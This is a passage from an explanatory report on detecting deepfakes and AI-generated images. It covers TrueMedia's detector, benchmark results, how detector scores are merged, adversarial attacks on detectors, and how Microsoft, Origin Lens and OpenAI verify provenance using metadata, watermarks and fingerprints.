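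A user could upload a file, paste a link to a post on a site such as TikTok or Facebook, or tag TrueMedia's bot under a post on X. The bot checked for new tags every five minutes, sent the picture or video for analysis, and posted a reply whose wording depended on whether the score was low, uncertain or high.

Each item then went through the detectors for its medium. According to TrueMedia's *FAQ*, most of the detectors came from partner companies and TrueMedia had developed the rest. Some looked for swapped faces, others for traces of particular image generators or signs of a cloned voice. One of the in-house audio detectors instead transcribed the speech and had a language model judge whether the wording, the story and the facts were plausible. TrueMedia reached a verdict by combining the detectors' votes, taking each one's confidence into account, a method that Kim credits to Etzioni.

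Kim reports an accuracy above 90 per cent on user-uploaded videos that the team had not used for training. Precision was about 92 per cent, and recall, the share of fakes that the system flags, was about 75 per cent. These figures are consistent only if fewer than about a third of the test videos were fake. In the collection that TrueMedia later released, 964 of the 2,036 videos were fake. At that share, the same precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 85 per cent.

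TrueMedia closed its service in January 2025, after analysing more than 60,000 items in less than a year, according to its closing notice, *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). In GeekWire's *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open-source its AI deepfake detector*, Etzioni explained that the service was expensive to run, that he had conceived it as a project for 2024, and that turning it into a business did not fit its charter. He also acknowledged that the "tsunami of disinformation" he had feared had not come, though he thought society was still unprepared for a large, coordinated attack.

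Kim adds a commercial reason. A leading social media company ran a pilot with TrueMedia on a surprisingly small budget. Kim found such companies ambivalent, because fakes can increase engagement and volunteers already check posts for free. Kim concluded that marking content at its source is much cheaper than detecting fakes afterwards, but dismissed C2PA as stagnant before the conformance programme existed. GeekWire reported that researchers at Georgetown University took over TrueMedia's technology in 2025, and people can now request access to a beta version on the new TrueMedia site.

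### How detectors did on the fakes of 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, March 2025) presents a benchmark built from TrueMedia users' submissions and posts that Community Notes on X had marked as possibly manipulated. The benchmark holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Earlier collections consisted mostly of fakes that researchers had made themselves, often with outdated methods. People had come across each item in this benchmark online and suspected it, so the genuine items are difficult to classify too.

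Seven people labelled the material. They traced items to their original sources, consulted professional fact-checkers and looked for signs of manipulation, such as lip movements that did not match the speech. They left out items whose authenticity they could not determine. The team's leader rechecked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with fewer than 10 per cent of them in every medium, so the researchers argue that a good detector should be at least 90 per cent accurate.

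They measured the detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The researchers ran three freely available detectors for each medium, retrained them on 60 per cent of the new material and tested them on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies. The table shows the best result of each kind.

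| Medium | Best open detector: AUC on its original tests | The same detector: AUC on the 2024 material | Best open detector after retraining: accuracy | Best commercial detector: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 69% | 82% |

Several of the open detectors did no better than guessing. Chandra and colleagues put the average fall in AUC at 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images, though the three video detectors in their results fell by about 41 per cent. The commercial detectors' lead in audio is less certain than it appears, because the labels partly depend on those detectors' results. When the labellers could not settle a recording from its source, they called it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

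The benchmark also leaves out much of what a newsroom receives. The researchers removed images and videos without realistic faces, so they would have excluded the picture of smoke over the city hall. They also tested the detectors individually, so the results do not show how TrueMedia's merged verdicts would have scored.

Detectors and generators have changed since then, but research from 2026 describes the same weakness. *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening* (2026) calls detection "a rather simple task" for good-quality images from generators the detector saw in training. Learning the traces of those generators can make a detector worse at recognising others. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that very large training sets do not remove the problem, because generators can produce many variations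 that rarely appear in ordinary sampling. They used the detector to steer a generator towards realistic images that were hard to classify, then trained on those images, which improved results on unseen generators in several benchmarks.

*HEDGE* (2026) also cites three recent benchmarks on which purpose-built detectors performed much worse after images had undergone realistic processing, including repeated processing of the same image. Young and colleagues' guess that good detectors are 95 per cent accurate therefore applies to favourable conditions. They also note that images are harder to detect when AI has filled in or extended only part of them.

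### Languages, music and skin tone

Accuracy varies widely between kinds of material, which an average score does not show. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, the retrained audio detectors were about 7 per cent less accurate on other languages than on English. Background music lowered their accuracy by about 18 per cent, mostly because they missed more fakes. Forgers often add music, so this weakness affects the recordings that matter most. For images, Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference by skin colour. They suspect the image detectors were too poor for a difference to show, so the result does not establish that detectors work equally well for all skin colours.

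TrueMedia was fairly open about such problems. It said in its FAQ that the tool worked in all languages, but with "varying results" for non-English audio, and that the detectors could flag short videos with many quick cuts as suspicious. Kim reports that compression and background noise led the detectors to flag genuine material. A real video from a bystander's phone, cut for TikTok and forwarded several times, could have all of these features.

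Detector developers mostly respond by using more varied training data. According to Kim, real-world fakes were scarce and too similar to each other, so TrueMedia's team generated its own, with poor lighting and people of different ethnicities. Kim calls this highly effective but gives no scores for separate groups.

The benchmark supports this answer only in part. Before retraining, two of the video detectors were on average about 21 per cent less accurate on videos that appeared to come from generators such as Sora, and retraining narrowed the gap to about 5 per cent. But for videos in which someone had altered an object, a place or a body instead of a face, the gap grew from about 17 to 35 per cent. Most video detectors are designed to look for faces first, and retraining them on more examples does not change this.

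Buyers cannot easily find out which product suits their material. Contracts with the seven companies required Chandra and colleagues to leave company names out of the results, so a newsroom in Nairobi cannot learn from the benchmark which company's product performs worst on Swahili. Young and colleagues, whose employer also develops detectors, recommend benchmarks that measure performance worldwide and in real conditions.

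### Merging the scores

Partnership on AI's *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools* gives two arguments for ensembles. Several detectors for the same kind of manipulation can make up for one another's mistakes, and detectors for different kinds can cover a wider range of fakes.

The way a service merges the scores can decide the verdict. Suppose three detectors give a picture scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, where 1 means certainly AI-made and each detector flags anything above 0.5:

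- In a majority vote, two of the three flag the picture, so the service calls it AI-made.
- The plain average is 0.57, which also counts as AI-made, but only just.
- If the third detector has the best record and its score counts three times, the weighted average is (0.9 + 0.6 + 3 × 0.2) ÷ 5 = 0.42, and the service calls the picture real.
- If one flag is enough, the picture counts as AI-made whatever the other two detectors report.

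A trained combiner replaces such fixed rules with a small model that learns how much to rely on each detector's score, using many items whose true origin is known. It might learn, for instance, that a low score from one detector means little when another has found signs of a swapped face. But the patterns it learns from these items may not hold for new material.

### What a second opinion is worth when fakes are rare

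Merging helps only if the detectors make their mistakes on different items. The effect is easiest to see when few of the items are fake. For a base rate b, a detector that catches a share t of the fakes and wrongly flags a share f of the genuine items is right in this share of its flags:

b × t ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

In an illustrative example, a platform checks 10,000 items, of which 100 (1 per cent) are AI-made. Each detector catches 95 per cent of the AI-made items and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

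| Rule | AI-made items flagged (of 100) | Genuine items flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Two must agree, errors independent | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Two must agree, the second repeats half of the first's false flags | 90 | 248 | 27% |
| Two must agree, errors identical | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Either one is enough, errors independent | almost 100 | 965 | 9% |

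If the two detectors' errors are independent, the second detector removes 95 per cent of the false flags and loses only five of the fakes. If it repeats half of the first detector's mistakes, most of that benefit disappears. The last row shows why it is risky to let any single detector trigger a verdict.

TrueMedia worked under much easier conditions, because people sent it things they already suspected. Of the images in its published collection, 39 per cent were fake. At that base rate, 92 per cent of the images flagged by the single detector in the table would be fake, which is about the precision Kim reports for video. A platform that scanned every upload with the same system could not expect similar precision.

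One cautious detector can do better than a pair of ordinary ones. The best commercial image detector in Deepfake-Eval-2024 had a precision of 99 per cent but caught only 71 per cent of the fakes, which implies that it wrongly flagged about one genuine image in 200. If it performed equally well where only 1 per cent of images were AI-made, between half and three quarters of its flags would be right. The range is wide because the published precision is rounded.

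### Two experiments with trained combiners

*Ensemble-Based Biometric Verification* (2025) tests combined detectors for banks that check customers' identities by their faces. Researchers from MIT and a Brazilian institute linked to the bank Itaú took published detectors that each did well on one kind of fake: swapped faces, images from diffusion models (the type behind most current image generators) or images from an older type called GANs. A trained combiner merged their scores on six collections of faces. The most accurate combination used this combiner with four detectors and reached up to 80 per cent accuracy.

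The benefit of combining detectors depended on which ones were paired. Two detectors of the same design, trained with different settings, caught more fakes together but were slightly less accurate than the better one alone. Pairing that better detector with one specialised in diffusion images raised accuracy by more than 3 per cent compared with the first pair, but the new pair did worse on two of the GAN collections. The researchers advise choosing detectors that differ in design, training data and strengths. They trained the combiner on examples from the same six collections they used to test it, so the results show that it can choose well among specialists for familiar fakes, but not how well it would perform on fakes from a new generator.

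Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, came closer to that question, with discouraging results. They built and deployed an ordinary ensemble of three open detectors. They ran one detector in three differently trained versions, so the combiner received five scores. On 2,000 faces, half of them generated, from a collection the combiner had not seen, the ensemble had an AUC of 0.990, slightly below the 0.996 of its best single detector. It beat that detector only after they refitted the combiner on faces from the same collection, and then by just 0.0025.

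Even these high scores may be misleading, because the real and generated face images were compressed differently, and a program could have told them apart from the file headers alone. On 80 screenshots from various sources, the researchers could not show that any detector, or the ensemble, did better than guessing. That sample is too small to rank the systems, and the generated faces came from StyleGAN, an older generator. Singh and colleagues say their work most needs a test on GenImage, which has over a million pairs of real and generated images and covers seven newer generators.

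Their most useful findings concern detectors that return no score, for instance because a file is damaged or a graphics chip miscalculates. Many programs then record a zero, which the combiner treats as full confidence that the picture is real. The researchers had avoided this by marking the score as missing, but they had not trained their combiner on missing scores. When four of the five scores were missing and the remaining detector classified the picture as real, the system reported a 99.85 per cent probability that the picture was AI-generated. One document received a probability of 100 per cent on one run and 2 per cent on another.

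The missing scores also came in groups, because the three versions of one detector prepared images in the same way. When that step failed, three of the five scores disappeared. Singh and colleagues found that requiring scores from at least two different designs before giving a verdict prevented both kinds of failure, without any retraining. Users of a detection service should therefore ask how many different designs contributed to a verdict, not only how many detectors.

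### Fooling a detector on purpose

The results so far assume that nobody is trying to fool the detectors. An opponent can make a detector classify an AI-made picture as real by adding a pattern too faint for people to notice. Software with full access to the detector can compute such a pattern directly. Young and colleagues cite research in which attacks reduced the share of fakes that some detectors caught to below 70 per cent, and in some cases below 30. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on seven image detectors, shows that good results on ordinary pictures do not mean that a detector is harder to fool.

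In adversarial training, developers train a detector on such manipulated pictures, labelled as fakes. In Microsoft's experiments, this method cut the success rate of attackers without access to the detector's inner workings from 41 to 2 per cent. However, Young and colleagues claim protection only against less sophisticated attacks, and an opponent may use patterns that the training did not include. In earlier tests of five detectors, Serrano and colleagues found that the benefit of adversarial training became less reliable when the attacker and the defender used different data.

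Keeping a detector secret also gives limited protection, because a pattern computed to fool one detector often fools another. Detectors rely on cues in the image, such as the regular traces that some generators leave when they enlarge a picture. Two detectors built on the same pretrained network, or trained on the same fakes, probably rely on similar cues, so a pattern that hides a cue from one tends to hide it from the other. An attacker can therefore develop a pattern using a freely available detector and use it against a private one.

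In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured how well attacks transfer between detectors. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of fake faces. They then attacked 2,000 manipulated images with two standard methods, changing no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255. On average, an attack made for one detector fooled another in 7 per cent of cases with the first method and 20 per cent with the second. When the two detectors shared a network design, the first method's success rate rose by about 22 percentage points. With the second method, shared pretraining added about 21 points and shared training fakes about 19.

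An opponent could do better than the low averages suggest, since they don't have to pick a practice detector at random. The researchers also took, for each image, whichever pattern worked best against the target. This succeeded for 64 per cent of the images, even when they excluded every practice detector that shared the target's design or its full set of fakes. That is an upper limit, because it assumes the opponent knows which pattern will work, but someone who could submit pictures to the target repeatedly could find out by trying.

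An ensemble makes the attack harder only if its members differ in these respects. In Singh and colleagues' system, three of the five scores came from one design, so an opponent who fooled that design could have decided a simple majority vote. TrueMedia's transcript detector should be much harder to fool this way, because a faint pattern in the sound would have to change the words that the software recognised. But a forger could get past it with a plausible script, and it could wrongly flag genuine speeches, many of which contain implausible claims.

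Young and colleagues also point out that the better a detector is, the more people trust it, and the more damage it does when it passes a fake as real. They would therefore give access only to trusted partners, limit the number of queries, and return a verdict without the score, because the score would help an opponent approximate the detector. In TrueMedia's last months, by contrast, anyone could query it, and the X bot's replies indicated how high the score was. TrueMedia then published its models, which helped the researchers who continued its work but also gave forgers detectors to practise on.

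Restricting access protects the detector but excludes the people who most need help, such as a small local paper that nobody has thought to make a trusted partner. *GODDS*, by Postiglione, Baldwin and colleagues, describes a compromise developed at Northwestern University, a system for journalists to which more than 50 have submitted material. It runs an ensemble, and a person helps prepare the report on each item. An analyst can trace a picture's source or notice smoke drifting against the wind, clues that no pattern in the pixels can hide, but can handle only a limited number of items a day.

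## Microsoft's rules for combining metadata, watermarks, fingerprints and classifiers

An editor who runs every available check on the picture of smoke over the city hall may get conflicting results. The manifest is missing, a detector finds a watermark, a fingerprint search returns three candidates, and a classifier gives a score of 0.4. To reach one answer, software can check the signals in a fixed order, most reliable first, and stop at the first strong result, or it can convert every result to a number and merge the numbers into one score.

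### A fixed order or a single score

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, propose a merged score for military commanders, courts and regulators. It draws on a signed manifest, a watermark and an attestation, which is a cryptographic proof that an approved model produced the file. Each check gives a score s between 0 and 1, each score has a weight w, and the total is

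L = 1 − (1 − w₁s₁)(1 − w₂s₂)(1 − w₃s₃)

For courts, the weights are 0.6 for the manifest, 0.3 for the watermark and 0.1 for the attestation. A picture with a valid manifest, a watermark score of 0.8 and no attestation has a combined score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.70. If a group chat has stripped the manifest, the same picture has a combined score of 0.24.

A merged score uses all the evidence, and several weak signals can add up to a fairly strong one. It also gives a court or a commander a single figure to compare with a threshold. But with this formula, anything a check finds can only raise the score. A camera's manifest and an AI generator's watermark on the same picture contradict each other, yet each would increase the score. The weights are also hard to justify. Even if all three checks succeed perfectly, the total is only 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.75. The proposed procedure converts this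 into a likelihood ratio of about 3 but requires at least 10 before a court accepts the file, so no file could pass.

Merging also requires deciding how to count missing results. Singh and colleagues, whose image ensemble gave wrong verdicts when some of its detectors failed, gave their trained combiner no scores, and it returned a 99.95 per cent probability that the picture was AI-made. When they entered zeros instead, it returned 0.06 per cent, though neither figure was based on any information about a picture. Detectors rarely fail, but most files in circulation have no manifest, so this problem would affect a merged provenance score most of the time.

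Microsoft's researchers chose to have the software check the signals in a fixed order. This keeps the signals separate, so the editor can see which check produced the answer and what that check can prove. However, the software ignores any evidence further down the list.

### Sixty combinations and five outcomes

Young and colleagues started from favourable conditions, in which a company generates and signs pictures in its own data centre and links each one's watermark and fingerprint to a stored copy of the manifest. The researchers then listed the results that each check could return after an attack or a technical fault:

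- The manifest can be missing, or present with a hash that matches the file, or present with a hash that does not.
- The watermark can lead to a stored manifest that matches the file, to one that does not match, or to no manifest at all. The detector may also find no watermark, or be out of reach.
- The fingerprint search has the same five possible results as the watermark check.

These results could combine in 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 ways. The researchers list 60 of these combinations and sort them into five outcomes. Most of the 15 they leave out would make no sense.

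| Outcome | Combinations | What the software found |
|---|---|---|
| Media validates | 16 | A valid manifest in the file, with a matching hash |
| Match | 4 | No working manifest in the file, but a watermark that leads to a stored one with a matching hash |
| Possible match | 8 | A fingerprint that leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash |
| Media modified | 10 | A watermark or fingerprint that leads to a stored manifest, but the file no longer matches it |
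| Indeterminate | 22 | Results that are missing or do not fit together |

Only "media validates" and "match" earn high confidence. Their 20 combinations come down to two situations:

1. The file carries a manifest from a trusted signer, and the hash in the manifest matches the file.
2. The file's watermark leads to a manifest in the company's store, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

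High confidence means that the file is exactly the one the signer signed and that nobody has altered the signer's statements. If Microsoft signed the file, and both generation and signing took place online, the researchers would also vouch that the statements are true.

Only 20 of the 60 combinations reach high confidence, which The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* calls sobering. That proportion is not a success rate, because the researchers worked through the logical possibilities and did not measure how often each one occurs. Sixteen of the 20 are the same situation, a valid manifest, counted once for each combination of states the other two signals might be in. Young and colleagues point out that most files will end up with no provenance until signing is more common.

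### From the manifest down to the fingerprint

The software works down the list like this:

1. It looks for a manifest. If the signature, the signer and the hash all check out, it reports that the media validates, and it stops without reading the watermark or the fingerprint.
2. If the manifest is missing or does not match, it looks for a watermark and fetches the manifest stored under the identifier. If that one matches the file, it reports a match and stops.
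3. If the stored manifest does not match, somebody or something has changed the file. A fingerprint comparison may support the link to the original, but confidence stays low.
4. If there is no readable watermark, it searches by fingerprint. Any result has the lowest confidence and needs a person to compare the two pictures.
5. If that fails as well, it reports that it cannot establish where the file came from.

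The group chat has stripped the city hall picture's metadata and compressed the image again, so it no longer matches the hash in the stored manifest and is classified as "media modified" with low confidence.

Oddly, a watermark gives high confidence here only if the file has not changed, apart from losing its manifest, even though watermarks are useful mainly because they survive changes. Software could in principle find the record of such a file without a watermark, by searching the store for the file's exact hash. The low rank of a "possible match" is also puzzling. Young and colleagues want a person to review these cases because fingerprints are imprecise, but a matching hash is equally strong evidence however the record was found.

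The path handles clumsy forgeries well, because if somebody attaches a manifest that does not match the file, the software moves on to the watermark and may recover the original record. A competent forger would strip the generator's manifest and sign the picture again as a camera photograph, using a key that validators trust. The software would then stop at step 1, even though the watermark still pointed to the generator. The 60 combinations do not include this case, and Young and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* tests a joint check of the manifest and the watermark, meant to catch such forgeries.

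### What the public sees, and what investigators see

Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools show only high-confidence results and that social media sites display validated manifests by default. They say anyone who also shows weaker results should label them clearly as such. They fear that people will take an approximate match as proof. They acknowledge a trade-off between showing less content reliably and showing more of it less reliably.

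The rule has a serious drawback for the city hall picture. The watermark is good evidence that a particular company's generator made the picture, but a public tool that followed the rule would not show readers this evidence. The rule protects people from wrongly believing the file is unaltered, but most readers of a news site simply want to know whether an AI made the picture.

Young and colleagues want companies to share signals too weak to show the public with people who do forensic work, including journalists and civil society groups. WITNESS, for instance, runs a rapid response service for suspected deepfakes, where a tool's output is only one part of a longer analysis. An uncertain result does less harm in such an analysis than on a public website.

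They also have practical reasons for assigning fingerprints to this group. Storing a short code for each picture is cheap, but a person can compare possible matches only if the company has also kept at least a thumbnail. Video needs codes for many frames and for the soundtrack. A company that later finds a weakness in its fingerprint method may be unable to convert its existing database to a new method.

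The 60 combinations do not include classifiers. Young and colleagues treat classifiers as the main defence against opponents who use open models, and as a last resort elsewhere. A company can also use a classifier to dispute a claim that its own model made a picture. The researchers do not treat a classifier's result as high confidence, partly because the most trusted detectors do the most harm when they are wrong, which they call a paradox.

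This is true of each error but not necessarily of the total. Suppose one detector misses 5 fakes in 100 and people believe its all-clear nine times in ten, while a worse one misses 30 and people believe it three times in ten. Users of the better detector would accept about 4 or 5 fakes in every 100, and users of the worse one about 9. The paradox is a good reason to word a strong detector's results cautiously, but not to prefer a weak detector.

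It is unclear how far Microsoft will follow its own rules. The Decoder, drawing on an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, made no binding commitment to apply them across its products. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist who took no part in the study, thought that industry-wide adoption of the rules would make it significantly harder to deceive the public, though states and other skilled actors could still get round them. In Microsoft's internal estimates, Young and colleagues considered 14 kinds of harm, such as blackmail and disinformation. They found that combining several methods might help more than using one alone, but that the expected benefit of each method was low for some harms.

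### Turning a record against the truth

The strongest case for strict display rules is attacks in which every technical check works correctly. Jessica Young, the study's co-chair, describes one in Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*. A genuine photograph shows a stadium where 80 per cent of the crowd supports the home team. Rival fans claim the crowd is fake. One of them uses an AI tool to alter a single person in a corner of the picture, and a checking service then labels the whole photograph as AI-generated.

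The AI tool records the edit accurately, so what viewers learn depends on the checking service. A service that reads just the watermark can report only that the picture was made or modified with AI. One that reads the manifest can show a thumbnail of the original photograph and mark the edited area, so viewers can see that somebody changed one face in the crowd. Young and colleagues therefore want checking sites to display the edited region and social media sites to let users download the full manifest.

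The defence depends on how platforms display provenance information, which varies a lot. In February 2026, Young and colleagues posted a picture made with Microsoft Designer, with its Content Credentials, on five platforms. LinkedIn showed the Content Credentials icon automatically. The labels they document on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube appeared after the person posting chose to declare the use of AI. An attacker could try to discredit a real photograph by making the same declaration when posting it.

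Photographers could protect themselves by storing their own manifests. If the stadium photographer had signed the original and kept its manifest in a shared store, an investigator could find the earlier version and its date. Young and colleagues raise this as a possibility, but nobody has settled who would run the store or who could search it. The databases in their analysis belong to one company and hold its records.

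In the opposite attack, somebody removes the generator's manifest and watermark from an AI image and signs it as a camera photograph, using a valid certificate stolen from another person's device. A careful validator can reject the image only if the owner has reported the theft and the validator's information is up to date. Otherwise the forgery meets every condition for high confidence and appears as a genuine photograph. Young and colleagues acknowledge this, but their answer depends on current lists of trusted signers, and in the Nikon case public tools ignored the revocations.

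In a third scenario, which needs no AI, somebody changes the date in a photograph's ordinary, unsigned metadata so that an old fire seems to be burning now. A validator that displays unsigned metadata spreads the false date, while a strict one ignores it.

### Signing on a device its owner controls

All the high-confidence combinations depend on the company signing pictures in its own data centre, where the administrators have good reason to keep the signing honest. On a personal computer, the administrator is usually the owner, and most operating systems let that person replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Many computers have a chip that stops anyone from copying the signing key, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program from using the key inside the chip. The owner could therefore get a valid signature on a false statement without copying the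 key.

Young and colleagues describe two components that would help, both possible with existing technology. One keeps the key in protected hardware. The other writes and signs the whole manifest inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor that other programs cannot enter. But the enclave cannot verify what it receives, so if an altered program sends it an AI image described as a photograph, it will sign that description. Closing this gap would require securing the route from the sensor to the enclave and redesigning most applications.

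Phones are better protected, because Android and iOS can detect whether someone has removed the system's protections and can confirm cryptographically that the expected signing program is running unaltered. Expensive cameras may have a protected chip, but cheap ones generally do not. Checking a record on one's own device is less risky than signing one there, because an owner who tampers with the checker mostly fools himself, although malware could also change the result.

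Refusing local signatures would exclude people who film in places without a reliable connection, and Young and colleagues think online signing is undesirable in some high-risk situations. They want tools to show valid locally signed records and indicate how secure the signing was. The conformance programme's assurance levels could supply that information, but C2PA had no guidance on how to display them when the study came out.

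Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* reports that a developer, Xusheng Li, examined the two apps and found that both embed an identifier, issued by a Microsoft server, in AI-generated pictures, even when the model runs on the user's own computer. If the watermark fails, Paint abandons the picture, whereas Photos delivers it and logs an error. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* reports that the same identifier also goes into the file's Content Credentials, which provides the link between watermark and manifest that Young and colleagues recommend. But the code that adds the watermark is on the user's computer, where Li was able to analyse it with help from an AI. Young and colleagues had warned that watermarks are easier to reverse-engineer when a local device inserts them.

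### Four layers on a phone

Loth, Conceicao Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *Origin Lens*, describe an open-source iPhone app that also works through a fixed order but shows its users far more than Microsoft would. It has four layers:

- It validates any C2PA manifest, including the signer's certificate and the hash.
- It searches ordinary metadata for traces of a generator, such as the settings that Stable Diffusion writes into a file.
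- It checks for watermarks such as SynthID through an outside service.
- If the user agrees, it runs a reverse image search for earlier copies.

The app treats a valid manifest from a trusted signer as high confidence, metadata traces and watermarks as medium, and a reverse image search as low. It shows the result as a colour: green for a valid manifest, purple for signs that AI made the picture, red for a broken hash or certificate chain, and orange for a missing manifest, an expired certificate or a file that the app cannot read properly. On an iPhone 15 Pro, the app checks the manifest of a 12-megapixel picture in less than half a second. Loth and colleagues give no figures for how often the result is right or how users understand the colours.

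Giving AI-made pictures their own colour is sensible, because a valid signature and an AI origin are separate facts. But the app can show purple because of either a signed manifest or unsigned text that anybody can type into a file. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph without a manifest could add a generator's settings to its metadata, and the app would presumably show purple. Under Microsoft's rules, a public tool would ignore that text. Orange has a similar weakness, because the Arizona election image that stopped validating within a year would get the same colour as a picture that never had a manifest, if an expired certificate was the cause.

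Loth and colleagues describe the app as "privacy-first", and its manifest and metadata checks run entirely on the phone. But when the app finds no manifest, it automatically sends the picture to the outside service to check for a watermark. Most pictures have no manifest, so most of what a user checks would leave the phone without the app asking first, although it does ask before a reverse image search. A journalist with a confidential source should therefore not rely on the "privacy-first" description.

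### OpenAI's path from a classifier to a checking tool

OpenAI started with a classifier, the signal that Microsoft puts last. In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), OpenAI said that metadata helped viewers only where browsers and platforms supported it, and that motivated opponents could evade watermarks fairly easily. A classifier seemed more likely to cope with simple changes such as screenshots. According to Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*, OpenAI released the image classifier slowly because it had already withdrawn a text classifier that was not accurate enough.

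In May 2024, OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* invited research laboratories and journalism non-profits to apply for access to a classifier designed to recognise only pictures from OpenAI's own DALL·E 3. In internal tests it caught about 98 per cent of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 per cent of pictures that no AI had made. It also flagged 5 to 10 per cent of pictures from other companies' generators. If users had submitted equal numbers of DALL·E 3 and other AI pictures, about 5 to 9 per cent of the AI pictures it flagged would have come from other companies' generators.

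The public tool that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 checks a picture for the company's own Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks, rather than judging it by appearance as the earlier classifier did. OpenAI says the tool builds on what it learned from that classifier. Since July, developers have also been able to run the check from their own software.

Unlike Microsoft's researchers, OpenAI accepts a watermark alone. According to OpenAI's help page, either signal indicates that the file was "generated by, or exported from, OpenAI tools", but a positive result does not show that the content is accurate, unedited or in its proper context. The editor with the recompressed city hall picture would get a useful answer if an OpenAI tool had made it. But a genuine photograph given a trivial edit in ChatGPT would presumably get the same answer.

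OpenAI's approach is better for ordinary readers, provided that the wording stays that modest. A watermark can show that a company's tool handled a picture even when the hash no longer matches, but readers need the manifest to learn how much the tool changed. Microsoft's researchers could keep their strict standard for claims about an exact file and still let public tools report what the watermark shows.

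### What a missing credential tells you

OpenAI's help page lists several reasons why its tool may miss a picture made with the company's products, such as the picture's age or the use of an unsupported product. Whether a missing credential should count against a picture depends on how many genuine files have one.

A missing credential multiplies the odds that a picture is synthetic by the share of synthetic files that arrive without one, divided by the share of authentic files that do. Suppose that 30 per cent of synthetic files and 2 per cent of authentic ones arrive with a credential, because the large AI companies sign their output and few cameras do. The factor is then 0.70 ÷ 0.98 = 0.71, so a missing credential slightly favours authenticity. If 90 per cent of authentic files had one, a missing credential would raise the odds that a picture is synthetic sevenfold (0.70 ÷ 0.10 = 7).

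The table applies both cases to 1,000 pictures, of which 200 are synthetic. All the figures are illustrative.

| | 2% of authentic files have a credential | 90% of authentic files have a credential |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures without one | 140 | 140 |
| Authentic pictures without one | 784 | 80 |
| Chance that a picture without one is synthetic | 15% | 64% |

The chance was 20 per cent before the check. The editor learns very little in the first case. Suspicion would be reasonable in the second, but more than a third of the pictures without a credential would still be genuine.

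If 90 per cent of authentic files had a credential when they were made, but platforms removed 95 per cent of all credentials before the pictures reached the editor, 197 synthetic and 764 authentic pictures would arrive without one. The chance that a picture without a credential was fake would go back to about 20 per cent. A missing credential could therefore count against a file that came straight from a photographer's camera, but not against one from a group chat.

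Like the World Privacy Forum, Young and colleagues think viewers may come to distrust content without provenance. They suggest that checking tools may need to display an explicit notice when they cannot establish a file's origin. They are thinking of people who film human rights abuses without access to the right equipment. An editor judging such footage has to use the rate at which those people's files carry credentials. If 90 per cent of press photographs carried credentials but only 2 per cent of footage from bystanders with old phones did, an editor who applied the press rate to bystanders would put the odds that a clip without credentials was fake about ten times too high.

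## An experiment in which metadata and watermark contradict each other

A file can also carry a valid credential and a watermark that contradicts it. Microsoft's decision path would miss the contradiction because it stops once a manifest validates. In March 2026 Alexander Nemecek and three colleagues, from Case Western Reserve University and the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately made such files and tested a way to detect them. They describe the work in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*.

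The contradiction can arise without anybody lying. Suppose the generator that made the picture of smoke over the city hall added both a manifest and a watermark. The group chat strips the manifest but leaves the watermark. The reader then crops the picture in an editing program that supports Content Credentials, and the program signs a new manifest that lists the crop. The signature is valid and the crop is recorded accurately. The manifest doesn't mention AI because the program had no record of where the picture came from, yet the watermark still identifies an AI generator. Somebody who wants to disguise an AI picture could do the same deliberately, without stealing a signing key.

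### Seven versions of 500 pictures

The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, using prompts on a wide range of subjects. They switched off the model's built-in watermark and added Meta's PixelSeal, which hides 256 bits in each picture. Their detector compared the bits it extracted from a picture with the expected 256 and reported a watermark if more than three quarters matched. An unmarked picture should match about half by chance. If its bits were random, the chance of passing the threshold would be less than one in a trillion.

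The team wrote two manifests. The accurate one contained a "created" action, named Stable Diffusion XL as the software and gave the source type for content produced by a trained model. The incomplete one contained an "edited" action, named an invented program called PhotoEditor and left out the source type. The team signed both with the same key, under a certificate it had issued itself.

The team also made three further sets of watermarked pictures, processing each in a different way before signing it with the incomplete manifest:

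- JPEG compression at an ordinary web quality;
- a 10 per cent crop, followed by enlargement to the original size;
- an imitation of a screenshot, which shrank the picture to 75 per cent, compressed it more heavily and enlarged it again.

This produced seven versions of each picture, or 3,500 test images. The researchers sorted the possible combinations of signals into the states below and named each one.

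| Valid manifest | AI watermark | Name of the state | What the file could be | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent zone | Almost anything | 500 |
| No | Yes | Fragile provenance | AI output that never had a record or has lost it | 500 |
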